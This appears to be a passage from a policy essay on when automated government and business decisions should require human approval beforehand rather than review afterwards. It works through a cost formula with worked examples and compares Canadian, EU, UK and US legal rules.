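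Governments may have less claim to this defence than individuals. Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule (2005), in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, argued that a state always chooses between policies, so it cannot excuse the deaths a policy permits by calling them omissions. They concluded that if executions deterred enough murders, a state might be obliged to carry them out. However, in 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council found that the existing studies could not show whether the death penalty deterred murder. Critics also objected that a state intends the deaths of the people it executes but not the deaths of murder victims it fails to protect.

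The objection that causing a death is worse than letting one happen has force for executions, where the state sets out to kill. It has much less force for a disability backlog, because the agency took on the job of deciding these claims and applicants cannot take them elsewhere. Similarly, an ambulance service that has accepted a call has a stronger duty to help than a stranger who walks past the accident. The objection is a reason for the agency to give a wrongful act somewhat more weight, but not to ignore deaths from waiting.

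Most organisations could keep better records of their failures to act. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that in September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone equipment. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and a requester who gets no answer within 30 days must notify the secretary's office. The order could push officials into approving unsafe equipment, because only refusals need a signed explanation. A benefits agency could avoid that bias by requiring a named official to explain both wrongful benefit cuts and deaths among people still waiting for a decision.

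## Calculating when approval first is worth its cost

An agency that is responsible for both its mistakes and its delays needs a way to compare them. For a whole class of decisions, such as benefit cuts, it can weigh the harm that human approval prevents against the delay and expense of requiring approval in every case.

### What approval saves

The calculation needs five estimates:

- e, the share of the software's actions that are wrong;
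- c, the share of those wrong actions that an approver stops;
- L, the loss to the person from one wrong action that nobody corrects;
- r, the chance that a later review finds a wrong action;
- s, the share of the loss that reversal and payment then restore.

Suppose software takes 1,000 actions and gets 5% of them wrong, and each error costs someone $2,000. Later review finds 90% of the 50 errors and restores 90% of the loss from each one it finds. The five missed errors cost $10,000 in total, and the other 45 still cost $200 each, or $9,000. The remaining loss is $19,000, or $380 per error.

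The errors that review misses add (1 − r) × L to the average loss per error, and those it finds add r × (1 − s) × L, for a total of L × (1 − r × s). Approval prevents this loss each time the approver stops an error, so it saves e × c × L × (1 − r × s) per case. If the approver stops half of the errors, approval saves 25 × $380 = $9,500 over the 1,000 cases, or $9.50 per case.

The agency has to weigh this against three costs. If an official who costs $40 an hour spends 15 minutes on each file, the time costs $10. Delay might cost $2 for each correct action. The official will also block some correct actions. If that happens to 2% of them, at $160 each, it adds about $3 a case. The total is roughly $15, so approval isn't worth requiring here.

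The US Supreme Court's test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* weighs much the same factors. The private interest corresponds to L, the risk of error to e, the value of extra safeguards to c, and the government's interest to the cost. Because successful claimants received back pay, the Court counted only the interruption in their income as a loss, which corresponds to a high s.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a related rule for software that reads financial documents. A person should check an entry if its chance of error exceeds the chance of error after checking plus the cost of the check divided by the loss. With the numbers above, the 5% chance of error exceeds 2.5% plus 0.75%, so the rule favours a check. But the rule leaves out later correction. If the loss is the $380 that remains after review instead of $2,000, the 0.75% rises to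 about 3.9%, and the rule no longer favours a check.

### The same software with different harms

The table keeps the error rate, the loss and the $15 cost fixed, and varies how well the agency can repair its mistakes afterwards.

| What happens after an error | r | s | Saving per case if approvers stop 50% of errors | Saving per case if they stop 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review usually finds it and repairs most of the loss | 0.9 | 0.9 | $9.50 | $1.90 |
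| Review usually finds it but repairs little | 0.9 | 0.1 | $45.50 | $9.10 |
| Review seldom finds it but could repair most of the loss | 0.1 | 0.9 | $45.50 | $9.10 |

If the approver is competent, the agency should require approval in the last two cases. Approval saves the same amount in both because the formula depends only on the product of r and s. A reversible harm that almost nobody appeals is therefore as strong a reason for approval as an irreversible harm that review nearly always finds. An agency that sorts its decisions only by whether it could undo them will miss the reversible harms that nobody reports.

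With these numbers, approval is worth its cost whenever r × s is below 0.7. If the harm is reversible, the agency could raise r × s above 0.7 by increasing r to about 78%, for example by auditing every case, and this might be cheaper than approval. If review can restore only a tenth of the loss, r × s is at most 0.1 even when the agency finds every error, so approval is still worth its cost.

The last column shows that an approver who stops one error in ten saves less than $15 a case in every row, even where the harm is irreversible. Such a weak check can still be worth having if the loss is much larger. At $20,000 an error, it would save $91 a case in the second row. An organisation that has never measured how many errors its approvers stop cannot tell how much their checks save.

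A weak approver can also increase losses. Suppose people assume that a decision with an official's signature must be right, so the chance of a later correction falls from 90% to 50%. In the first row, the average loss per case would rise from $19 without approval to $49.50 with it, before counting the official's time. The formula leaves out this effect because it uses the same chance of later correction with and without approval.

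The formula also ignores the possibility that approvers and reviewers catch the same obvious errors. If the approver in the first row stopped only errors that review would have found anyway, approval would save $5 a case instead of $9.50. The formula counts what the harmed person loses but not what the agency spends on repairs, which would strengthen the case for approval if included. It also uses one average loss, although a stopped allowance may lead to a bank charge for one household and the loss of a home for another.

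Waiting for review also adds to the cost of approval. If each day's delay costs $2 per correct action, an 18-day wait raises that cost above $45.50, and approval is no longer worth requiring in any row. An agency short of staff can review only some cases. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that, with a fixed number of reviews, it is best to review the cases with the largest expected saving after the cost of review. Each additional review then saves no more than the one before.

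### Finding realistic numbers

An agency can easily overestimate the chance of later review, because it sees only the errors that come back to it. In Medicare Advantage, for example, private insurers provide public health cover to older Americans, and doctors often need the insurer's agreement before treatment, known as prior authorization. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals.

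That amounts to about 380,000 successful appeals, but r depends on how many of the other 3.6 million refusals were wrong. If 10% were wrong, appeals found about half of the errors. If 50% were wrong, appeals found about 17%. People probably appeal when they have a good case, so the share of wrong refusals among the rest may be well below 80%. Some reversals may reflect missing paperwork rather than a bad decision. An insurer could estimate the share by having doctors re-examine a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

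Insurers in other markets also reverse many refusals. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* reports that 47% of appeals succeeded in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the Affordable Care Act marketplaces.

A system may attach a confidence score to each item it reads, but a decision usually depends on several items, so the decision's error rate can be higher than that of any single item. If a benefit decision uses ten entries, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 90%.

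### Waiting is worth something only if someone learns

Environmental economists worked out in the 1970s when it is worth postponing an irreversible step. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar one the same year. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) presents a simple version in which someone must decide whether to develop a piece of land now or later. Development is permanent, and its future benefits are uncertain until later. Whoever develops now cannot use what they learn later. The extra value of deciding after learning is called option value, or quasi-option value.

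The same reasoning applies to a removal order. Suppose that removing someone with no right to stay is worth $500 to the public, that a wrongful removal costs $6,000, and that the record is wrong in 5% of cases. Removing everyone immediately gives an average benefit of 95% of $500 minus 5% of $6,000, or $175. If an official can identify the wrong records within a week, the agency can wait and remove only people with no right to stay. This raises the average benefit to $475 before subtracting the cost of the week's delay, so the option value of waiting is $300.

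The formula e × c × L gives the same result when the approver stops every error and nobody can repair the harm later. If nobody reviews the file during the week's wait, c is zero and the agency bears the drawbacks of the delay without learning anything from it. Fisher makes the general point that postponing a decision is valuable only because the decision-maker learns by waiting.

*Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi 2020) models a regulator whom others will judge once the results are known, and finds that such a regulator limits or delays approval even when no new information is coming. An approver who expects blame for approving a bad decision but not for leaving a file unread has the same incentive. Waiting can also do permanent harm, as OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out about global warming. It can do the same to a disability claimant with no income.

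Option value may matter less than getting the basic estimates right. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but better estimates of the forests' value justified much more. By analogy, an agency with limited time should first work out how often its software is wrong and how much its errors harm people.

Sometimes an organisation can learn an activity's effects only by allowing it. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study a regulator in this position, who can later stop the activity at a cost. Suppose the activity is equally likely to gain 10 a year or lose 14 a year. Allowing it for one year loses 2 on average. But the regulator can then let it run for three more years and gain 30 if it turns out well, or stop it if not. The average result of allowing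 it is therefore 13 minus half the cost of stopping, so the regulator should forbid the activity only if stopping it would cost more than 26.

This argument supports trying out software on decisions that are easy to undo, even if it may perform badly, but it gives little support for testing each decision on the person concerned. Australia's Robodebt scheme in effect sent bills and waited to see who could disprove them, which was cheap for the government but hard for people who had lost their payslips. Any estimate of how hard a decision is to undo has to include the burden on the person who bears the mistake.

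Ottaviani and Wickelgren also show that a firm may deliberately make its activity harder to undo, to discourage a regulator from reversing it. Their example is Facebook integrating WhatsApp with its own platform after buying it. An agency can also make its actions harder to undo without intending to, for instance by selling a disputed debt to a collector. The more control an organisation has over s, the less an outsider should rely on its promise to correct mistakes.

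### Regulation beforehand and liability afterwards

Governments face a similar choice with dangerous activities, which they can control by setting safety rules beforehand or by making people pay for harm afterwards. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares the two on four points. Liability works well when firms know their own risks better than a regulator does, and it usually costs less to run, because courts act only when harm occurs. Regulation works better when firms could not pay for the harm they might do, or could escape being sued.

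Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) shows how two weaknesses of liability combine: firms may not be able to pay for all the harm they cause, and they may never be sued. A firm's expected payment is the chance of a lawsuit multiplied by the harm or its assets, whichever is smaller. If a firm could do $100,000 of harm, owns $40,000 and has a 50% chance of being sued, it expects to pay $20,000, so it takes only as much care as if the harm were a fifth of its real size. Regulation avoids this problem, but the regulator can't see each firm's risk and has to set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous.

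Shavell finds that it is usually best to use both regulation and liability. The regulatory standard should then be lower than it would be under regulation alone, because liability gives the riskier firms a reason to exceed it. If lawsuits are rare enough or firms poor enough, liability adds nothing. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, add that courts make mistakes and that unpredictable lawsuits can discourage useful activity, which is another reason to set standards in advance.

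Prior approval resembles regulation, and retrospective review resembles liability. A low chance of review weakens an agency's reason to be careful, just as a low chance of being sued weakens a firm's, so a low r may also raise e. But Shavell asks what makes firms careful. Having to pay $1 million for a death may make a firm careful, but the money doesn't help the person who died, so compensation can be a good deterrent and still leave s near zero.

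### What is a day of liberty worth?

One objection to the formula is that nobody has agreed on a value for liberty or family life, so an agency could choose a low L and use the formula to argue that no one needs to check its removals.

One way to avoid putting a money value on harms is to compare them with each other. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson (2022) asked people whether they would rather be the victim of a particular crime or spend various periods in jail. Respondents judged a day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as a serious assault, the researchers report in The Appeal's *Virtually no one is dangerous enough to justify jail*. Crime victims gave almost the same median answers as people who had been jailed or had a relative who had been. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing risk assessment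 tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detention.

The survey's respondents were answering hypothetical questions, and a parent who might lose custody would probably rate jail as worse than they did. Comparable figures for losing a child or a country would be harder to get. Still, the survey provides a measure of the harm of detention that doesn't depend on what the detaining authority would like to pay.

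An agency can also use the formula to find how large the loss must be for approval to be worth its cost. In the second row of the table, the answer is about $660. People can agree that losing a home is worse than that without putting an exact price on it. The price matters more if errors are rare and checks are expensive. For example, a thorough check of a removal file might cost $400 and catch half of all wrongful removals. If only 1% of removals are wrong and r × s is 0.1, the loss has to exceed about $89,000. Many people would put the loss from a wrongful removal above that figure, but the case for approval would then depend on a specific number that others could dispute.

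### Rights and the sum of small delays

A deeper objection is that the formula lets many small inconveniences outweigh one person's ruin. If a check slightly delays 100,000 people, and each would pay a dollar to avoid it, the formula values the delay at $100,000. That doesn't seem to justify the agency imprisoning one innocent person to spare them the delay.

No amount of checking removes every error, so even an agency that respects rights has to decide when to stop. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in the essay *Principle, Policy, Procedure* that people have a right to a procedure that gives proper weight to the injustice of a wrongful conviction, and the same weight for everyone, but no right to the most accurate procedure imaginable. On that view, an agency may use the formula provided that L includes the injustice as well as the wages and rent, and that the agency doesn't lower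 L for unpopular groups.

Using the formula to add checks is also safer than using it to remove them. Where the law or a basic right requires a person to decide, the calculation can only help the agency choose how much time to give that person.

### Errors that come in batches

An average error rate doesn't show whether errors come steadily or all at once. Software that gets an average of 1% of 10,000 monthly decisions wrong may make about 100 errors every month, or none for years and then 10,000 in one month after a faulty update. The formula gives both cases the same result, but 10,000 people appealing at once would overwhelm the reviewers, so r would fall. Shelters and legal aid offices would also fill up, which would raise L.

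Holding a batch and checking part of it helps. Suppose each official catches half of the errors they see, and the agency has officials check 30 randomly chosen files before a batch takes effect. They will almost certainly notice at least one error if half the batch is wrong, and have about a 79% chance of doing so if a tenth is wrong. This takes 30 reviews instead of 10,000, though a sample that small will usually miss an error that affects one file in a thousand.

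*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reaches a similar conclusion for AI agents, whose unchecked mistakes can affect their later actions. In its model, if errors don't spread, the lowest-cost policy is to review every action when the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of review, and to review none otherwise. If errors do spread, reviewing only some actions can be best. For example, when the expected harm per action is a little under a third of the review cost, the lowest-cost policy is to review about a fifth of the agent's actions. The paper presents this as a conceptual model, not an estimate, so the fraction is only an illustration.

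### Thresholds for categories of decision

An agency can calculate all five quantities once for each category of decision and publish the result. Calculating them for every file would take longer than checking the file, and would let officials adjust the numbers to get the answer they wanted. Separate thresholds are more complicated than a single one, but *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* shows that a single confidence level is not generally best when errors differ in their consequences.

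When the numbers are too uncertain, an agency can sort decisions by observable features. Ghanem proposes five for software security: how severe a mistake would be, how quickly someone could undo it, whether there is time for a competent review, whether an independent test can check the action, and whether an attacker could influence it. He ranks reversibility first because it "converts an error into a cost". Based on the formula, an agency could also consider how often errors actually get corrected, since a benefit cut reversible in a day may stand for years if the claimant doesn't appeal.

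Categories have to be narrow enough to separate people whom the same decision affects differently. If one claimant in ten has no savings and would lose $20,000 from a wrongful cut, while the others would lose $200, the average loss is $2,180. With the 5% error rate, an approver who stops half the errors, and r × s at 0.81, requiring approval for every cut would save about $10 a case and fail the $15 test. Requiring it only for claimants without savings would save $95 a case. If the agency can identify these claimants, it should require approval for their cuts, let the others go through, and audit whether it has sorted people correctly.

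## Legal thresholds for requiring a human decision

An agency that sets its own thresholds must still obey the legal ones. Lawmakers usually specify a degree of severity above which a person must take part, either before the decision takes effect or afterwards if someone asks, rather than calculating a saving per case. Few of these rules mention reversibility, and the clearest one that does is Canadian.

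### Canada's four levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds federal departments that use software to make or help make decisions about people's rights, privileges or interests. The Treasury Board is a committee of ministers that oversees how the government runs itself. The directive took effect in 2019, and its 2023 version sorts systems into four levels.

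| Level | Impact | Reversibility and duration | Can software decide alone? | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | Yes | Nobody in particular |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible, short-term | Yes | Nobody in particular |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse, ongoing | No | The department's most senior official |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | No | Treasury Board |

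At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision, and the department must specify earlier points at which people step in. The rule covers approvals as well as refusals, so an application that the software would have approved must still wait for a human decision.

Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. A draft from the previous autumn, the government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the requirement that a human make the final decision at the top two levels. It added that people must review the software's output for accuracy and appropriateness at those levels, and must be able to override it at the lower ones. The government's May 2026 guidance still makes the extent of human involvement depend on the level, and *Law at the Speed of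 AI* (2026) restates the requirement, though it cites the 2023 version. The requirement has very probably survived the amendment, but a department should take the exact wording from the directive itself, because summaries often follow the older text.

The directive leaves out many decisions that can do irreversible harm. It covers about 97 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive excludes the Canada Revenue Agency and the armed forces, and departments need not apply it to national security systems. It also does not bind the provinces, which run child protection and most welfare payments.

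The directive also excludes software that only performs calculations or applies a clear legal rule without judgement. The guide's example is a program that rejects applicants under 18 where the regulations set that minimum age. This is reasonable if the facts are right. But a program that compares a permit's expiry date with today's date may exercise no judgement either, and a wrong date in the record could still lead officials to remove the wrong man. Germany similarly lets authorities issue fully automated decisions if a law permits it and the decision involves no discretion. Both countries treat discretion as the source of danger, but the agency's two mistakes were factual.

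### Scoring one system

Departments find a system's level by answering the questionnaire in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points and 41 questions about safeguards worth up to 77. A system that scores up to 25% of the risk points is at level I, up to 50% at level II, up to 75% at level III, and above that at level IV. If the safeguards earn at least 80% of their points, the department deducts 15% from the risk score.

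Suppose a department scores two versions of a tool that selects people for removal from the country. One applies fixed rules to a few records, while the other learns from past cases and uses more data. The maximums in the table are official, and the other points are invented.

| Risk area | Maximum | Fixed rules | Learning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 8 | 8 |
| System | 17 | 6 | 6 |
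| Algorithm | 15 | 2 | 8 |
| Decision | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 52 | 40 | 40 |
| Data | 55 | 20 | 26 |
| **Total** | **169** | **84 (50%), level II** | **96 (57%), level III** |
| Total after the 15% deduction | | 71 (42%), level II | 82 (48%), level II |

Both versions can send the same man abroad by mistake, and both score 40 out of 52 for impact. Only the learning version needs a human final decision, and it too falls to level II if the department can show enough safeguards. These include consultation, privacy protection and records of how the system reached its results. They may well prevent some errors, but they do not make a removal easier to undo. Safeguards can bring any system with a risk score between about 86 and 99 below the threshold. Canadian immigration law has its own rules about who may order a removal, so the example shows how the scoring works, not what a department could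 lawfully do.

Reversibility has little weight in the total score. Only one or a few of the 20 impact questions concern it, and the whole impact area accounts for 31% of the points. A system with all 52 impact points and none elsewhere would therefore be at level II. The data area is worth more, at 55 points. If the least and most reversible answers differ by three points, the choice between them changes the score by less than 2 percentage points, which matters only to a system already close to a boundary between levels.

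The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they do not know the answer. A department that does not know whether people can recover from its mistakes will therefore score lower than one that knows they cannot.

Adding up points has some merit. A long questionnaire makes officials consider things they might have overlooked, and a fixed scale makes it harder for them to pick the level they want. A simple change would keep these advantages. If the department rated the harm as severe and difficult to reverse, the system would go to level III whatever its total. The 2024 draft instead made reversibility less prominent. The 2023 text ended the description of each level with a separate sentence about reversibility, but the draft moved it into a longer list that also covers the technology, the clients and the sensitivity of the data.

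### Where Canadian systems have landed

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) makes many of the country's most consequential decisions about individuals. It had published seven assessments by December 2023, according to its reply to a parliamentary inquiry, *CIMM* (2023). Its tool for sorting visa applications from abroad and its tool for the spouses and partners of people in Canada were both rated level II. The directive does not prevent software from deciding alone at that level, but a department can still choto involve officers, so the rating does not mean that software refuses visas.

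*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the assessment of the visa tool with what applicants wrote about the process on Reddit. It found that applicants experienced waiting and uncertainty as serious consequences in themselves, which the assessment did not capture well. Reddit users are not a cross-section of applicants, and people unhappy with a decision probably post more often. Still, the assessment's questionnaire consists mostly of fixed answers, so a department could complete it without learning that a two-month delay had made someone miss a funeral.

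Since 2018, IRCC officers have also used a tool called Chinook to view summaries of applicants' files. Lawyers have complained that the refusals are generic, and IRCC replies that Chinook is a spreadsheet tool that makes no decisions. Under the scope guide, that would not exempt a new tool, because the guide covers simple software as well as AI and includes summaries that officers use to judge eligibility. But the directive applies only to systems developed or bought after April 2020, or significantly modified since then, so an older tool can be exempt because of its age alone.

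### The European ban on purely automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a lower threshold than Canada's level III. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Future of Privacy Forum (2022), a think tank, traces the rule to the EU's 1995 data protection directive.

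Ending a benefit or a contract clearly has a legal effect. For similarly significant effects, the EU's data protection authorities look at whether a decision could seriously affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. Any of these can be enough, so the rule can apply even when the harm is not lasting. A refused loan or the loss of a home may qualify.

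Regulators and the EU's Court of Justice read Article 22 as a ban, so an organisation generally has to involve a person before the decision takes effect. The law firm Law & More's *Automated decision-making* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for a human to intervene. A bank that relies on consent can therefore refuse a credit card application at once and have an employee look at it only if the applicant objects. The threshold of severity is the same whether Article 22 requires human approval beforehand or allows review afterwards.

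An organisation cannot avoid the ban by having someone approve automated decisions without considering them. The Dutch data protection authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes the EU guidelines, which require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", but notes that nobody has yet fully defined "meaningful". The law firm Ropes & Gray gives the example of recruitment software that scores 500 CVs overnight and shows a manager the best ten. The manager glances at the list and invites all ten, so nobody has looked at the 490 applicants the software left out.

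In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score to a lender, which refused a woman a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision. If the court had accepted this argument, neither company would have owed the woman a proper explanation, since SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender did not know how the score was calculated. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD), describes the test as whether the recipient bases its decision on the score "in a decisive way".

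Under the ruling, a European child protection office that used a score like Allegheny's would have to check how often its staff departed from the score. The court did not say how heavily staff must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. Allegheny's screeners overruled many scores, so an office with a similar record might well be able to show that its staff made the decisions, but an office that followed nearly every score could not.

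In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR. At present, regulators do not consider automation necessary for a contract if a less intrusive method would work. Under the Commission's wording, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The AI Act amendments that became law in July 2026, collected in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, were in a separate bill and leave the GDPR unchanged. If the Article 22 change also passed, a lender that now needs a person to review refusals could have that person review only the refusals that applicants appeal.

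### Reversibility in the AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 lists high-risk uses of AI, including recruitment, credit scoring, some policing and border control. Before the Commission adds to the list, Article 7(2) requires it to consider several criteria, including how easily people can correct or reverse a system's results. The act adds that outcomes harming health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible".

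This wording settles the hard cases in advance. A wrongly refused benefit may harm a fundamental right, so the Commission could not call the refusal easily reversible just because the agency pays people back. But like the courts' presumption that DiSarro criticised, the criterion cannot distinguish an allowance delayed by a week from a year abroad. It also helps only to decide which systems go on the list, and an organisation that uses a listed system does not have to apply the criterion to each decision.

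Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, which includes being able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The article does not require them to approve every result, so an employer could comply by assigning someone to watch the software and intervene when something looks wrong.

The rule is stricter for software that identifies people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This would have helped Jalil Richardson if the two people had looked at his time cards as well as his face. The EU or a member state can drop this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum officials if it considers it disproportionate. Even then, the police may not make a decision that harms someone legally based on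 the match alone.

The 2026 amendments postponed these obligations until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including remote identification, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to the law firm Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Another part of the act, in force since February 2025, requires approval first but allows for emergencies. Police who want to identify people in public places in real time need prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority. In an urgent case they may start without it, but they must apply within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the results.

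### Britain's change of default

Britain kept Article 22 after it left the EU and then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The threshold is still a legal or similarly significant effect, but the law no longer generally forbids organisations from letting software decide alone. They must instead tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and have a person review it if they ask.

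The law still requires prior human approval mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnicity or religion. To automate those decisions fully, an organisation needs the person's explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a basis in law or a contract. The threshold therefore depends on the kind of data used rather than the harm the decision could cause. A council whose software uses only income data could stop a housing payment before anyone has read the file, even though the tenant might be evicted. A decision with mild effects would face the stricter rule if it were based partly on health records. Other laws may still require a person to decide in particular cases, and public bodies must also make decisions fairly.

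The safeguards differ for the police. If telling a suspect about an automated decision would harm an investigation, officers may act on it without telling them, but a person must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. This review at least doesn't depend on a complaint from a suspect who doesn't know that software was involved.

These rules don't cover decisions in which a person was meaningfully involved, so their scope depends on what counts as meaningful involvement. The regulator's older guidance, written for the previous law, did not treat a decision as solely automated if somebody weighed up the result before applying it to the person. According to Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, the regulator intended to publish updated guidance in spring 2026, and ministers can define the term in secondary legislation. The ministers' power could matter more than the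 guidance, because a broad definition would let an organisation with a hurried approver avoid even the duty to offer a review.

### American rules

The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions, so the rules vary by state and by type of decision. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024 that let people appeal harmful decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and lending, with a human review if that was technically feasible. The act made an exception where offering the appeal would not be in the person's best interest, for instance if delay could endanger their life. Colorado's SB 26-189, from 2026, also relies on review after an adverse outcome.

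California's privacy regulator takes an intermediate position. Under regulations that businesses must follow from January 2027, people can opt out of automated decisions about lending, housing, education, work and health care and have a human decide from the start. But a business need not offer this choice if it lets people appeal to a reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. The regulations treat a human decision beforehand and a human appeal afterwards as alternatives, and the appeal will usually be cheaper for the business because fewer people will use it. The regulations apply only where software replaces or largely replaces human judgement. A person's involvement takes a decision outside the rules only if that person knows how to interpret the output, considers it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result.

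California's SB 947, a bill from the 2026 session, would require an employer to corroborate an automated system's output before using it to discipline or dismiss someone. If the software records a warehouse worker as idle for 40 minutes, a manager would have to look for other evidence, such as the shift log or a supervisor's account. This requirement resembles Eurasia Review's test for face matches. In October 2025, the governor vetoed SB 7, an earlier bill that would also have restricted automated discipline and dismissal.

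In a 2024 memo, the White House budget office told federal agencies to identify any actions that AI could not take without additional human oversight, and to let people opt out in favour of a human where practicable. The memo that replaced it in April 2025 covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It requires suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, a timely human review for people who appeal, but it includes no general right to opt out. Under the new memo, agencies largely choose which classes of decisions, if any, to check in advance.

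### Approval first and review afterwards

| Rule | What triggers it | When the person acts | Is reversibility part of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | A score at level III or IV | Before | Yes, as one item among many |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Legal or similarly significant effect | Before, or on request under the exceptions | Only through the guidelines, which mention permanent effects |
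| AI Act, Article 14 | Use on the high-risk list | During use; before acting on a remote biometric match | Yes, when the Commission adds to the list |
| UK act of 2025 | Legal or similarly significant effect | On request afterwards; before, for some uses of sensitive data | No |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Adverse outcome | Afterwards | No |
| California privacy rules | Decisions on lending, housing, education, work or health care | Before if the person opts out, or on appeal | No |
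| California, SB 947 | Discipline or dismissal | Before | No |
| US federal memo of 2025 | Legal, material, binding or significant effect | Agency chooses; review on appeal | No |

General laws have been moving from human approval before a decision towards review afterwards. Britain and the US federal government have relaxed earlier rules, and the European Commission has proposed to do the same. Colorado has not made this shift, because its 2024 act already provided for review only after the decision.

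There are good reasons to have a person review automated decisions only on request. Article 22 applies to a refused credit card as well as a lost home, and having a person read every card refusal is expensive when most are right and the rest are easy to correct. Green argues that officials often approve files without reading them. If so, careful review for people who ask may protect more people than requiring an official to approve every decision.

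But a review on request helps only people who ask for it, and few do, as the appeals in Medicare Advantage showed. Lawmakers could at least require organisations to audit some of the decisions that nobody contests.

The larger fault is that most of these laws have one threshold for all serious decisions. When lawmakers replace human approval before a decision with human review after it, they do so for reversible and irreversible decisions alike. A delayed loan and a benefit cut that makes a family lose its home both have a legal or similarly significant effect. Canada's scale distinguishes between them in principle, though its scoring can blur the difference.

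Older, more specific laws fill part of the gap. These laws determine who may order a deportation or take a child into care, which general data protection rules do not, and in the United States *Goldberg* still requires a hearing before a state stops welfare payments. The newer rules that require a human decision first are also narrow. They cover remote biometric matches and dismissals, and several American states forbid health insurers from letting software alone refuse treatment. In each case lawmakers chose a kind of decision whose harm they could describe. The general laws therefore matter most for losses that no specific law covers, such as a closed bank account or a private tenancy refused by a screening program. A rejected tenancy applicant may have to find somewhere else to live before the review is finished.

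## Rules that let algorithms approve but never deny

Under a one-way rule, software may approve a request on its own, but only a person may refuse it. The humanitarian aid model in *AllotNet* follows this rule. Canada's directive is stricter for the most serious decisions, where even an approval must wait for an official. A one-way rule delays only the applications that the software can't clearly approve, so it saves the most work where most applicants qualify.

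### A caseload of 1,000

Suppose 1,000 people apply for an allowance each month and 800 of them are entitled to it. Officials spend half an hour on each application. They wrongly refuse 5% of the people who qualify and wrongly pay 10% of those who don't.

The agency then introduces software that checks applications against tax and address records and grants the clear ones. It approves 612, 12 of them by mistake, and sends the other 388 to officials. These cases are harder, so officials now spend 45 minutes on each and wrongly refuse 10% of those who qualify.

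| Who decides | Cases a person reads | Hours of work | Wrong refusals | Wrong grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials decide everything | 1,000 | 500 | 40 | 20 |
| Software decides everything | 0 | 0 | 200 | 12 |
| One-way rule | 388 | 291 | 20 | 31 |
| One-way rule with suspicious officials | 388 | 291 | 50 | 21 |

Under the one-way rule, 612 people get an answer the same day, and wrong refusals fall by half. The agency saves 209 hours, worth $8,360 at $40 an hour, but makes 11 more wrong payments. If each wrong payment costs $2,000 and the agency recovers none of it, the rule is worth adopting if a wrong refusal costs the applicant more than about $680.

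In the last row, officials assume that an application the software didn't approve is probably bad. They refuse a quarter of the qualified people in the queue, and so turn away more qualified people than before the agency bought the software.

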